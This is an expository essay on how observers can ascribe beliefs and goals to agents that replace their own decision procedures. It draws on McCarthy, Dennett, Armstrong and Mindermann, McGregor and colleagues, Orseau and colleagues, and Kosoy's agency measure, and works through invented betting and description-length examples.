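# Attributing beliefs and goals to agents that rewrite their own decision procedures

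## What it means to ascribe beliefs to an agent that changes how it reasons

Ascription means assigning beliefs and goals to a system to explain or predict what it does. People do this with one another, with animals and with machines. They normally assume that a system reasons the same way in everything it does, but some agents break that assumption. A program can compute a new decision procedure and then adopt it, so that it chooses its actions by one procedure on Monday and by another on Tuesday.

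An agent that rewrites its decision procedure starts with an original procedure, O, and replaces it with a successor, S. An observer can ascribe beliefs to such an agent in two broad ways. On the single-agent reading, one set of beliefs and goals covers the agent's behaviour before and after the change. On the replacement reading, S has beliefs or goals of its own, which the observer has to ascribe separately. To choose between these readings, the observer needs some idea of what makes an ascription good.

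### Ascription as a tool of prediction

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His smallest example is a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them, but he chose the example because its simplicity makes clear what ascription involves.

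McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when its full listing is available. Two are that the program's current state is usually hidden and that simulating it might be a billion times too slow. Another, which bears directly on O and S, is that the difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe. He also described time-sharing systems, which divide one computer among many users. Maintainers who often had not written these systems altered them bit by bit for years, and it still helped them to ask whether the system believed that a user's quota had run out. So ascribing beliefs to a program can remain useful after its code changes.

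McCarthy defined belief using a predicate B(s, p), true when the machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p, rather than by identifying belief with some part of the machine. He listed criteria for judging a whole predicate of this kind. Beliefs should change reasonably and not too fast, with new ones following from old ones or arriving as observations or messages. The observer should treat changes of internal state as changes of belief as far as that is reasonable. McCarthy also preferred more economical ascriptions, meaning those with fewer beliefs and beliefs that vary less from state to state. On his definition, the machine believes p in state s if B(s, p) is true for every reasonably good B.

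The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguished three ways of predicting a system. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the system's material. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, as people do with alarm clocks. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will pursue its goals in light of those beliefs. For Dennett, having a belief just means being a system whose most predictive interpretation of this last kind includes that belief. A lectern does not count as a believer, even though "it wants to stay where it is" predicts its behaviour perfectly, because everyone already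 knew that it would stay put.

For Dennett, a system's internal mechanism matters only through its effect on what the system does. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts something as an intentional system "whatever its innards". So if an agent rewrites its decision procedure to run faster but give the same answers, its beliefs have not changed. The hard cases are those in which the rewrite changes how the agent acts.

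The ordinary concept of belief may not apply to an agent that changes how it reasons. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy warned that belief has meaning only within approximate theories, and that people who use the concept beyond the limits of those theories have to improvise, because common understanding does not settle how to extend it. He also doubted that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals.

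McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, are more confident that the basic pattern is well grounded. Their rule is to expect an agent to behave in ways that would bring about its goals if its beliefs were true. They argue that even a scientist with no intuitions about minds would arrive at something like this rule. In their thought experiment, a ball drops from one of two chutes, and in over 90% of trials a blob on the floor ends up beneath that chute within five seconds. From the blob's top speed and where it will finish, the scientist can work out which side of the floor it must be on after three seconds, without knowing its mechanism. Once she also knows what can causally affect the blob, she can ask what behaviour would produce the outcome in a world that may differ from the actual one, and that imagined world plays the part of a belief. This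 reasoning assumes that past trials are a guide to the next one. If the agent changes its decision procedure, that assumption may no longer be justified, unless the observer has some reason to see the change as part of the pattern.

### Policies, priors and utilities

Decision theory gives these ideas a more exact form. A history is the record so far of what an agent has done and observed. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses before it receives evidence. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent values them, and the expected utility of a policy is the average score it leads to, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If p(e) is the prior probability of environment e, h stands for a complete history and U is the utility function,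 the expected utility of policy π is

EU(π) = Σ_e p(e) Σ_h Pr(h | e, π) U(h).

In the simplest case, an agent cares only about money and assigns rain a probability of 0.5. For this agent, buying a ticket that costs 0.3 and pays 1 if it rains has an expected gain of 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2.

An agent can change its forecasts a great deal without changing how it reasons. Suppose a forecaster thinks a month is equally likely to be wet, with rain on 80% of days, or dry, with rain on 20%. Its probability of rain on the first day is 0.5. If it rains that day, its probability that the month is wet rises to 0.8, and its probability of rain the next day rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is ordinary learning, because the rule that turns evidence into forecasts has stayed the same.

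*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He keeps in mind every game he might be playing and rules some out as he observes more. He may act to gain information, but only about which game he is playing, and he never has to think about changing the way he thinks. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, so she can change her own reasoning too.

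### Consulting, installing and building

Emmy could use another program in at least three ways, and an observer should keep them apart.

She could consult the program by running it, reading the output and weighing it as she would a weather report. Her own procedure still determines her next action, and she can discard the output if it is absurd.

O could install the output, S, as her own decision procedure. S would then select her actions, using whatever memory, sensors and limbs O had. If S turned out to be absurd, O could no longer use her old procedure to reject it.

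Or she could build a separate agent, start it running and then shut down. McCarthy's criteria apply to ascriptions to a particular machine, and here there are two, so the observer can ascribe beliefs to the new machine without explaining how the old one's beliefs turned into them. How much this differs from installation depends on what carries over. An agent that copies its whole memory into a new body and then shuts down has done something very close to installing a successor in the old one.

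*Embedded Agency* treats learning over time, major self-improvement and the making of powerful tools as cases of one problem, in which an initial agent tries to get a more intelligent successor to serve its goals. This grouping makes sense for questions of trust, but it obscures a difference that matters for ascribing beliefs and goals, which is that making a powerful tool plainly results in a second agent, while learning plainly does not.

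Installation lies between them, and the notion of a policy does not determine where. If the history includes the program's output, a single policy can cover the entire episode. Under this policy, the agent acts as O would until the output appears, then acts as the output dictates. An agent that consults a program and always follows its advice has the same policy. The policies of a consulting agent and an installing agent differ only after outputs that the consulting agent would have refused to follow, and the observer may never see such an output.

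### Whether an agent can replace all of itself

We might still be able to treat the system as a single agent if some part of it stayed the same through every installation. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, a preprint under review, Perrier (2026) argues that some part always does, at least temporarily. When a system modifies itself, one part acts on another, and the acting part must stay unmodified for as long as the change lasts. Perrier points to designs that fix such a part in advance. For example, the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite would help, keeps the background it uses for these proofs.

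Perrier's algebra represents an update as an operator U on the states of a system, and a lasting property as a projector Π, an operator that picks out the states having that property. The property survives the update if UΠ = ΠU, which means that the update never takes a state that has the property to one that lacks it, or the reverse. An update may also change the tests that the system uses to tell its own features apart. If the system describes itself using those changed tests, then describing itself and then updating will generally give a different result from updating and then describing itself. Perrier allows for exceptions in which the differences cancel. In all other such cases, the claim that this is still the same system holds only relative to a frame, a choice of which features to treat as fixed.

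The premise that some part of the agent must stay fixed during a rewrite is hard to deny for a single step, but it supports the single-agent reading less than it seems to. Part A could rewrite part B, and then the new B could rewrite A. Some part stays fixed during each step, yet after two steps nothing of the original is left. The fixed part may also have no bearing on belief. A routine that copies S into memory and starts it running can stay exactly the same while every opinion the agent had about the weather changes. Perrier's argument therefore rules out replacing everything in one step, but leaves open whether any belief survives.

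### O, P and the weather

An invented example illustrates the choice between the readings. O assigns a probability of 0.5 to rain tomorrow. It then runs a program P, which outputs either S-rain, a procedure that acts as if the probability of rain is 0.9, or S-dry, which acts as if it is 0.1. O installs whichever procedure P outputs, which in this example is S-rain.

On the single-agent reading, O expected each output with probability 0.5 and already believed that rain had probability 0.9 if P output S-rain and 0.1 if P output S-dry. These beliefs fit O's starting forecast, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Installing S-rain was then a response to new evidence. On the replacement reading in its plainest form, O saw no connection between P and the weather, and installing S-rain replaced one prior with another. The table shows the probabilities O would have held at the start under each reading,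 assuming it thought the two outputs equally likely.

| | S-rain and rain | S-rain and no rain | S-dry and rain | S-dry and no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent reading | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Replacement reading, no link | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(P is a fully specified program, so O's uncertainty about its output is uncertainty about the result of a computation, which takes a theory of its own.)

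On either reading, S-rain will pay up to 0.9 after the installation for a ticket worth 1 if it rains. McCarthy's criteria, which he did not apply to a case like this, don't favor one reading over the other either. On the single-agent reading, the jump from 0.5 to 0.9 is reasonable because P's output is something like an observation, and the underlying conditional beliefs stay constant. The replacement reading ascribes fewer beliefs to O, none of them about P, but it leaves a sudden change without a reason. McCarthy wanted both few beliefs and little change, and here an observer can have one only by giving up some of the other. He expected equally good rival ascriptions to be rare, just as a cryptogram almost never has two solutions unless it is very short, but one installation followed by one bet is too little behavior to rule out either reading.

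His rule about agreement still lets the observer ascribe two beliefs with some confidence, because both readings put O's credence at 0.5 before the change and the installed procedure's at 0.9 after it. The readings disagree over what O believed, before the change, about rain *given* that P outputs S-rain.

That is a belief O can act on before the change, and so the place to look is the price O would pay to run P. Suppose there is a prize of 1 for a correct forecast of rain or no rain, and nothing for a wrong one. O values only the prize, less any fee. Without P, either forecast has a 0.5 chance of being right, so O expects 0.5. If O holds the conditional beliefs of the single-agent reading, it expects the installed successor to be right with probability 0.9 whichever one appears:

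0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

It should therefore pay any fee up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An O that sees no link between P and the weather expects the successor to be right half the time, as O itself would be, so it should pay nothing.

Intermediate fees are also informative. If O would pay at most 0.2, it expects the successor to be right with probability 0.7, but the successor will bet at odds of 0.9 or 0.1. O sees some value in P, but too little for a single prior to account for the bets both before and after the change.

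Watching O run P for free is much weaker evidence, at least when only the forecast prize is at stake, because an O that sees no link is indifferent and might run P anyway. Other stakes change this. Suppose the agent will later be able to buy, for 0.8, a ticket worth 1 if it rains. O at 0.5 and S-dry would decline, but S-rain would buy. An O that sees no link expects that purchase to lose 0.3, so with an even chance of S-rain it should pay up to 0.15 to avoid the installation. An O with the conditional beliefs expects the purchase to gain 0.1, so it should pay up to 0.05 to go ahead.

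The fee also shows the difference between consulting and installing. Suppose O is convinced that P gets the weather backwards, so that rain has probability 0.1 after S-rain and 0.9 after S-dry. O should pay 0.4 to consult P and then forecast the opposite. But it should demand at least 0.4 to install the output, because the installed procedure will make the wrong forecast nine times in ten and O will no longer be there to reverse it.

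### Three candidates for the believer

In the example, the beliefs could belong to the original, the successor, or the whole process that runs from O through P to S. The original's beliefs explain why the agent ran P and how much it would have paid to do so. The successor's beliefs predict the bets that follow. Beliefs ascribed to the whole process would have to do both.

If O would pay 0.4, they can, because the upper row of the table and a desire for the prize together explain the fee and every later bet. An observer who uses that row never has to say that one believer replaced another. If O would pay nothing, no single prior can explain the bets while the goal stays the same, because a prior with no link in P still gives rain a probability of 0.5 after S-rain appears, and S-rain bets at 0.9. The observer could keep one believer only by changing the goals as well, for instance by supposing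 that the agent wants to hold rain tickets for their own sake once S-rain has appeared. McCarthy noted that beliefs and goals may need to be treated together, and here the number of believers depends on whether they are.

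## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

One installation and one bet were too little evidence for the observer to choose between the single-agent and replacement readings. Suppose she now has all possible behavioural evidence, because she knows the agent's complete policy, which covers every possible fee for running P and every output P might produce. She can predict the agent perfectly, but she still can't infer its beliefs and goals, because many combinations of beliefs and goals lead to the same policy.

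### A goal that fits any policy

For any policy π that specifies exactly one action after each history, we can define a utility function U_π that equals 1 for a complete history in which the agent followed π at every step, and 0 for any other. An agent that maximises U_π will follow π whatever it believes about the weather, because the weather does not affect whether it followed π.

This works just as well for an agent that rewrites itself. One policy covers its behaviour before and after the installation, and that policy has a utility function of this kind, so the observer can always claim that the agent had one goal throughout. But she has to know the whole policy before she can write the goal down, so she learns nothing new from it about what the agent will do.

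Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved something more general about agents that may be irrational. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. They construct three compatible pairs that are plainly useless as explanations:

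- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and follows π anyway.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function R_π that pays 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function −R_π.

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Suppose that the account of the agent we would endorse takes 1,000 bits. A short program, say 20 bits, can compute the policy π by applying that account's planner to its reward function, so π takes at most 1,020 bits. Another short program turns π into any of the three useless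 planner-reward pairs. So none of these pairs can be much more complex than the good account, and they may be much simpler.

Simplicity doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. If a planner p and reward R are compatible with the policy π, then so is the pair that reverses both the reward and the planner's response to it, and this pair takes only a few more bits to describe. An observer relying only on simplicity couldn't tell whether a chess champion is trying to win or is trying to lose and consistently failing.

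The proof shows that the useless pairs are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the good account is longer, and their evidence concerns people. A good account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate and how far for wine, and cultures differ in what they count as rational. A program that maximises expected utility almost exactly might have a good account as short as the useless ones, but the observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

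Their remedy is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be inferred from observation. They argue that people must share some of these, since people often agree about what someone else wants. They don't discuss agents that replace their own procedures, but their pairs can easily describe such agents. One pair has a constant reward and a planner that uses O's methods until the installation and S's methods afterwards. Another has a constant planner and a reward that depends on whether the installation has happened. If both produce the same policy, the observer needs a normative assumption to prefer one of them.

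### Trading beliefs against goals

A natural assumption to add is that the agent maximises expected utility without error. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, but another ambiguity survives it. If the agent is unsure which state s it is in, gives each state probability p(s), and assigns utility U(s, a) to taking action a in state s, then the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ_s p(s) U(s, a).

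Beliefs and values affect the choice only through the product p(s)U(s, a). So we can pick any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply p(s) by it, divide U(s, a) by it, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This changes the expected utility of every action by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same.

The successor S-rain, for example, pays up to 0.9 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains. The obvious explanation is that it gives rain a probability of 0.9, but it could also have kept O's probability of 0.5 and come to value money nine times as much on wet days as on dry ones.

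| Explanation of S-rain | Probability of rain | Value of 1 unit of money if wet | Value of 1 unit if dry | Product, wet | Product, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New belief | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New goal | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

At a price of c, the buyer gains 1 − c on a wet day and loses c on a dry one. For the agent with the new goal, the ticket is therefore worth

0.5 × 1.8 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × 0.2 × c = 0.9 − c,

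which is exactly what it is worth to the agent with the new belief.

Watching the agent learn doesn't reveal whether its belief or its goal changed. Suppose it sees clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. With the new belief, its odds on rain rise from 9:1 to 18:1. With the new goal, they rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but money is still worth nine times as much to it on wet days. Either way, it will pay up to 18/19, or about 0.95.

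The fee test has the same weakness. An O that would pay 0.4 to run P seemed to believe that P's output was linked to the weather. Suppose instead that O sees no link and gives each of the four combinations of output and weather a probability of 0.25, but values money at 1.8 when the output matches the weather and at 0.2 when it doesn't. Multiplying each probability by the value of money in that case gives 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which are the probabilities that O had on the single-agent reading. This O will therefore also pay up to 0.4. We can infer O's beliefs from the fee only if money is worth the same to O in all four cases.

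That assumption is usually safe for small sums, although it fails for someone with a leaking roof, who needs money more when it rains. It is less safe for an agent that has just replaced its decision procedure, because the replacement may have changed what the agent values.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, accept that inferring beliefs and preferences from behaviour is circular. An observer needs to know an agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from its choices, but needs to know something about its preferences to infer its beliefs. They therefore describe beliefs and preferences together.

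### Beliefs and goals as a single object

In their framework, a transducer represents the agent's behaviour. It consists of a probability distribution over the agent's next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for each possible output and each input that might follow it. A transducer describes how the agent would behave from now on, but not its internal state or its past. Once O has installed S-rain, the agent's transducer specifies bets at 0.9 and contains no record of the installation.

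The observer explains a transducer by imagining a world for it, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. This world takes in the agent's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal of success or no success, which the agent never sees. The agent's goal is to succeed at least once. If no policy has a higher chance of doing so in a given teleo-environment than the agent's own, the observer may attribute to the agent the beliefs and goal that this teleo-environment represents. The real world can be quite different, since an agent may have false beliefs.

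Ascriptions of this kind are easy to find, because every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment, for example one in which a single departure from the policy destroys all further chance of success. This is another form of U_π. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves the result about deterministic policies. It also shows that a policy that randomises is never the only optimal one among all policies, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, they are too.

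The framework also covers how an ascription should change over time, which is what an observer of O and S needs. Suppose a policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε. The agent takes action a and senses s, and π′ is the policy it has from then on. McGregor and colleagues prove that π′ is optimal for ε′, the teleo-environment that the observer gets by conditioning ε on a, on s, and on success *not* having occurred at that step. They call this value-laden filtering. (Filtering is the usual name for keeping beliefs up to date about something that changes.)

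Value-laden filtering can condition on a failure that the agent never saw and that may not have happened. Suppose an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. On the first step it either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell the two apart. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. If the agent updated in the ordinary way, it would conclude that it was probably in X and choose A, and its chance of having succeeded at least once would stay at 0.9. Choosing B raises that chance to 1. An optimal agent therefore acts as if it were certainly in Y, and an observer using value-laden filtering ascribes that certainty to it. The observer can avoid ascribing this strange belief by starting from a modified teleo-environment in which success can occur only once, so that ordinary Bayesian updating works.

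For an agent with no limits on its memory or computation, beliefs that update by value-laden filtering are always permissible. If they were not, then after some history another policy would do better in ε′ than π′ does. A policy that followed π but switched to the better policy after exactly that history would then have done better than π from the start, which contradicts the assumption that π was optimal.

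McGregor and colleagues call such a combination a splice. Installation also produces one, since an agent that follows O until P outputs S-rain, and S-rain afterwards, is O spliced with S-rain along that history. They don't discuss agents that rewrite themselves, but their theorem applies to this one. If the agent's whole policy, including installation, is optimal for some teleo-environment, then S-rain is optimal for the updated version of that teleo-environment. Every deterministic policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, so if the agent is deterministic and unbounded, the observer can always keep interpreting it as a single agent.

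That holds even for an O that would pay nothing to run P, because a contrived teleo-environment can change what O wants.

Bounded agents have the most reason to run P, but they need a separate condition. McGregor and colleagues model a limit on memory or randomness as a class T of policies available to the agent, and count a policy in T as optimal if no other policy in T does better. The proof can then fail, because the spliced policy may lie outside T. Their sufficient condition for value-laden filtering is that T is closed under trajectory splicing, meaning that splicing any two policies in T, along any history that is possible for them, gives another policy in T.

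The class of deterministic policies meets this condition. If more than one output is possible, the class of policies with a fixed, finite number of memory states does not, because an agent may need extra memory to recognise the history at which it should switch. The class of policies that may flip a coin at most once also fails, because a splice could flip a coin before the switch and another after it.

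In a simple version of the absent-minded driver, a standard problem in decision theory, a driver wants to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. He has to carry on with the same probability q at each exit, so he succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at q = 0.5. Once he passes the first exit, an observer who updates the beliefs ascribed to him on that fact will treat him as believing he is at the second. Given that belief, he should turn off with a probability as close to 1 as he can manage, but he turns off with probability 0.5. He therefore looks irrational, although his policy was the best available to him at the start. McGregor and colleagues conclude that no ascription to the optimal driver in their version updates by value-laden filtering.

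If O is bounded in this way, the observer may be unable to carry O's beliefs forward to S by updating them. But the condition is only sufficient, so she doesn't have to give S separate beliefs just because it fails.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to say which permissible ascriptions are better. They also can't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because both beliefs describe the same state of the world. This matters for O, which knows exactly which program P is but not what P will output.

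### Comparing agents with devices

One way to rank explanations is by length. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of description. A device description states how the system's inputs lead to its outputs, and an agent description states what the system is trying to achieve. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the shape of the path. A thermostat is a borderline case because its device and agent descriptions are similar in length. A device description of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, would take a huge list of numbers, but the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

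Their method gives agents and devices a prior probability of one half each, and then applies Bayes' rule. If M_g is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over possible devices, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The experiments used a small grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible goal for an agent was to reach one of the balloons. A device reacted only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, and there are about 10^14 deterministic devices of this kind. Some paths were better described by a device and others by an agent.

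A goal like U_π isn't one of the four goals in this experiment, so it can't distort the result. If all computable descriptions are allowed, the contrast between agents and devices weakens, because a device description can include a general-purpose planner and so exceeds the agent description by at most the planner's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising computation time as well as length, which reduces the problem.

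They also allowed for agents that change goals. At step t, their prior assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to switching goals and t/(t + 1) to keeping the current one. At step 16, a switch is therefore 16 times less likely than no switch, which adds a penalty of four bits, plus the bits needed to specify the next goal. A system that changed goals only rarely still counted as an agent. This is close to a replacement reading for goals, with an explicit penalty for each replacement.

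### Kosoy's measure of agency

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed a score for how agentic a policy is, which also suggests a way to infer the agent's goal. She calls it the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM. For a policy π, it is

g(π) = sup_{U, M} [ min { K(π′) : E_M(π′, U) ≥ E_M(π, U) } − K(U, M) ].

U is a computable utility function that gives each infinite history of actions and observations a value between 0 and 1. M is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. It determines the agent's Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments that M can generate with short programs. E_M(π, U) is the expected utility of π under that prior.

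The set in curly brackets contains the complexity of every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by the standard of U and M. The minimum is the complexity of the simplest such policy. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and the prior, and "sup" is the highest value over all choices of U and M (or the limit, if no choice reaches it). A policy scores highly if some goal and prior have a short joint description and no simple policy does as well by their standard.

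Suppose that π takes 500 bits to describe, and that for some goal and prior that take 60 bits together, the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 450. This pair scores 450 − 60 = 390. The contrived utility function U_π has to contain a description of π, so it takes about 500 bits itself. The simplest policy that does as well as π under U_π takes at most 500 bits, since π itself qualifies, so U_π scores roughly zero or less. A rock's policy of doing nothing might take only five bits, in which case the rock can't score much above five, whatever goal we try.

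The reversed goal also does badly, though it is nearly as short as the original. A policy that is very good at winning is very bad at losing, so some very simple policy will usually be at least as good at losing. ADAM avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making a normative assumption of its own, that an agent tends to do well by its own goals.

Kosoy lists four properties of the score:

- The policy of AIXI has an infinite score. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises expected utility under a Solomonoff prior, and no program can compute its policy.
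- A computable policy can't score much above its own complexity. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
- There are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores, close to their own complexity.
- A different choice of the reference machine used to measure K changes the score by at most a constant.

The last property concerns only the machine that the observer uses to measure complexity. The machine M, which fixes the agent's prior, matters much more. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or hostile choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. So an observer who can choose any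 prior can justify almost any behaviour. ADAM limits this by penalising long descriptions of M.

#### Whether the goal is unique

Kosoy first considers how to infer the goal in the easier case where the observer already knows the prior. The candidate goals are then the utility functions with the highest or near-highest scores. She expects the answer to be stable only for highly agentic policies, since there is no canonical way to ascribe a goal to a rock.

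Even then, small changes to the rewards on a limited number of occasions might not change the best policy. Kosoy therefore conjectured a weaker kind of uniqueness, in which the utility function is determined only locally, up to scale and zero point. If AIXI has the same policy for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, then every infinite history should have an initial stretch such that, for some numbers α > 0 and β, U₁ = αU₂ + β for all histories that begin with that stretch.

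The conjecture is false as stated. A counterexample uses an action that the optimal policy never chooses. U₂ equals U₁ except after that action, where U₂ is always zero. The policy is optimal for both, because making an unchosen option worse gives no reason to choose it. But after that action U₁ may vary while U₂ is constant, so no positive α relates them. Kosoy accepted this counterexample and suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

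A reader then proposed another kind of counterexample, in which always repeating one action is optimal for two utility functions that don't agree locally. That policy is simple, so its score is finite, unlike AIXI's. He suspected the problem would persist for uncomputable policies, but he had no example.

Because of this failure, if O would always run P, its behaviour only loosely limits how much it values the futures in which it doesn't run P. The observer can assign those futures any value low enough that O would never choose them.

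#### Short programs that run for a very long time

Another objection to ADAM is that some very capable agents may have low scores. A program could pursue a goal U by brute force, approximating the optimal policy more closely the longer it runs. Describing this program takes C bits for the general search method, K(U) bits for the goal, and a few more for the search length. Those few bits can specify an enormous search length because the Ackermann function A grows extremely fast, and about log k bits are enough to specify A(k, k). The resulting policy is close to optimal but takes only about C + K(U) + log k bits to describe.

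ADAM subtracts the complexity of the goal, so most of what remains is C + log k. The observer might find a somewhat shorter goal that the policy also serves, but the objector argued that this can't raise the score above about 2C + log k. If C is 200 and log k is 10, the limit is 410 bits, however well the agent performs. The argument is heuristic, and it assumes that a program built to pursue a given goal achieves that goal at least as well as the same kind of program built to pursue another.

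Kosoy replied that the point is important and that she already knew about it. She regards this version of ADAM, which ignores computation time, as a toy model. A realistic version would use a complexity measure that accounts for computation time.

This flaw is serious for agents that rewrite themselves. S is the output of P, so "run P and take the output" describes S, and S can be more complex than P by at most a constant. If P is a short program that spends a year searching for a better decision procedure, ADAM gives S a low score however good the result is, because P contributed only computation, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count.

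Several other questions about ADAM are open. Kosoy has proposed two variants that replace the minimum with a probability, so the score depends on how unlikely a randomly generated policy is to do as well. She doesn't know whether they agree with the original up to a constant. She conjectures that a program with access to random bits can't, on average, produce policies that score much higher than the program's own complexity. A random policy may need a long description, but it usually doesn't serve any short goal well. For a policy with n memory states, the score is at most of order n log n, and she asks whether scores of order n occur for infinitely many n.

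### Simplicity applied to O and S

None of these authors compares the two readings of O and S, but one way to do so is by description length. In an invented example, a utility function takes 30 bits, each prior takes 50, and a rule for when to switch from one prior to another takes 10. The single-agent reading needs one utility function, one prior, and O's expectations about how P's output relates to the weather. It needs no switching rule, because those expectations already explain why O runs P and how it bets afterwards. The replacement reading needs the utility function, two priors and the switching rule.

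| | O's expectations take 15 bits | O's expectations take 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent reading | 30 + 50 + 15 = 95 | 30 + 50 + 50 = 130 |
| Replacement reading | 30 + 50 + 50 + 10 = 140 | 30 + 50 + 50 + 10 = 140 |

With the shorter expectations, the single-agent reading takes 45 fewer bits to describe. If we halve a description's weight for each extra bit, as Orseau and colleagues do, the odds in its favour are about 35 trillion to one. With the longer expectations, it takes only 10 fewer bits, which gives odds of 1,024 to one. But a different programming language could easily add or remove 10 bits on either side, so simplicity barely decides the second case.

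The totals also depend on whether the observer can describe one prior by reference to another. If the successor's prior differs from O's in only one number, describing it as "the same, but with rain at 0.9" might take 5 bits. The replacement reading would then total 30 + 50 + 5 + 10 = 95 bits, the same as the shorter single-agent reading.

Another replacement reading keeps O's prior and gives the successor a new *goal*, as in the example where S-rain values money nine times as much on wet days. This reading needs two utility functions, one prior and the switching rule, for a total of 30 + 30 + 50 + 10 = 120 bits. It is shorter than the 140-bit reading with a new prior, and shorter than the single-agent reading whenever O's expectations take more than 40 bits. But it comes out shorter only because we assumed that utility functions take fewer bits than priors, and that assumption is no evidence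 about whether the agent changed its mind or its values.

A short description also has to fit the behaviour. Suppose O sometimes makes mistakes, and repeatedly refuses to pay a small fee to run P. Each refusal might have a probability of 1/32 under the single-agent reading but be almost certain under the replacement reading. Each refusal then reduces the single-agent reading's lead by five bits, so two refusals cancel a lead of 10 bits and nine cancel a lead of 45.

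When there is very little behaviour to explain, both readings may be longer than a bare list of what the agent did. The observer could perhaps write down one installation and one bet in 40 bits without mentioning beliefs or goals. Ascribing them shortens the description only when the agent faces many different bets and fees, and by then the number of bits needed to describe O's expectations about P may matter most. Few extra bits are needed if O has a compact general view of which programs predict the weather, but many are needed if O has a separate opinion about each possible output.

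## Agents that hold beliefs about the programs they run

The fee that O would pay to run P depends on which output O expects and on what O thinks it would learn about the weather from each output. Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the output. P is fully specified, so its output follows from its text, and an ideal reasoner who knew every consequence of what it knew would give the true output a probability of 1 without running P. A real agent has to run P or find a shortcut. Until it does, it has computational uncertainty (also called logical uncertainty), which is uncertainty about what a fully specified program will output.

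In 2019, Kosoy proposed a model of agents that have this uncertainty and can reduce it, which she called "Turing reinforcement learning". Like other reinforcement learning agents, hers learns from rewards by trial and error, but it also has a computer on which it can run programs. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research, she calls it a metacognitive agent instead. The old name suggested that the agent could recover from any mistake it made while learning, and she wanted the model to include mistakes it couldn't recover from.

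### The core and the envelope

Kosoy divides the agent into a core, which learns and decides, and an envelope, which is the computer. The core acts on the outside world and observes it. It can also send a program to the envelope and read the output if the program finishes in the time available. The core's history includes its interactions with both the world and the envelope, so its policy specifies which programs to run as well as what to do in the world.

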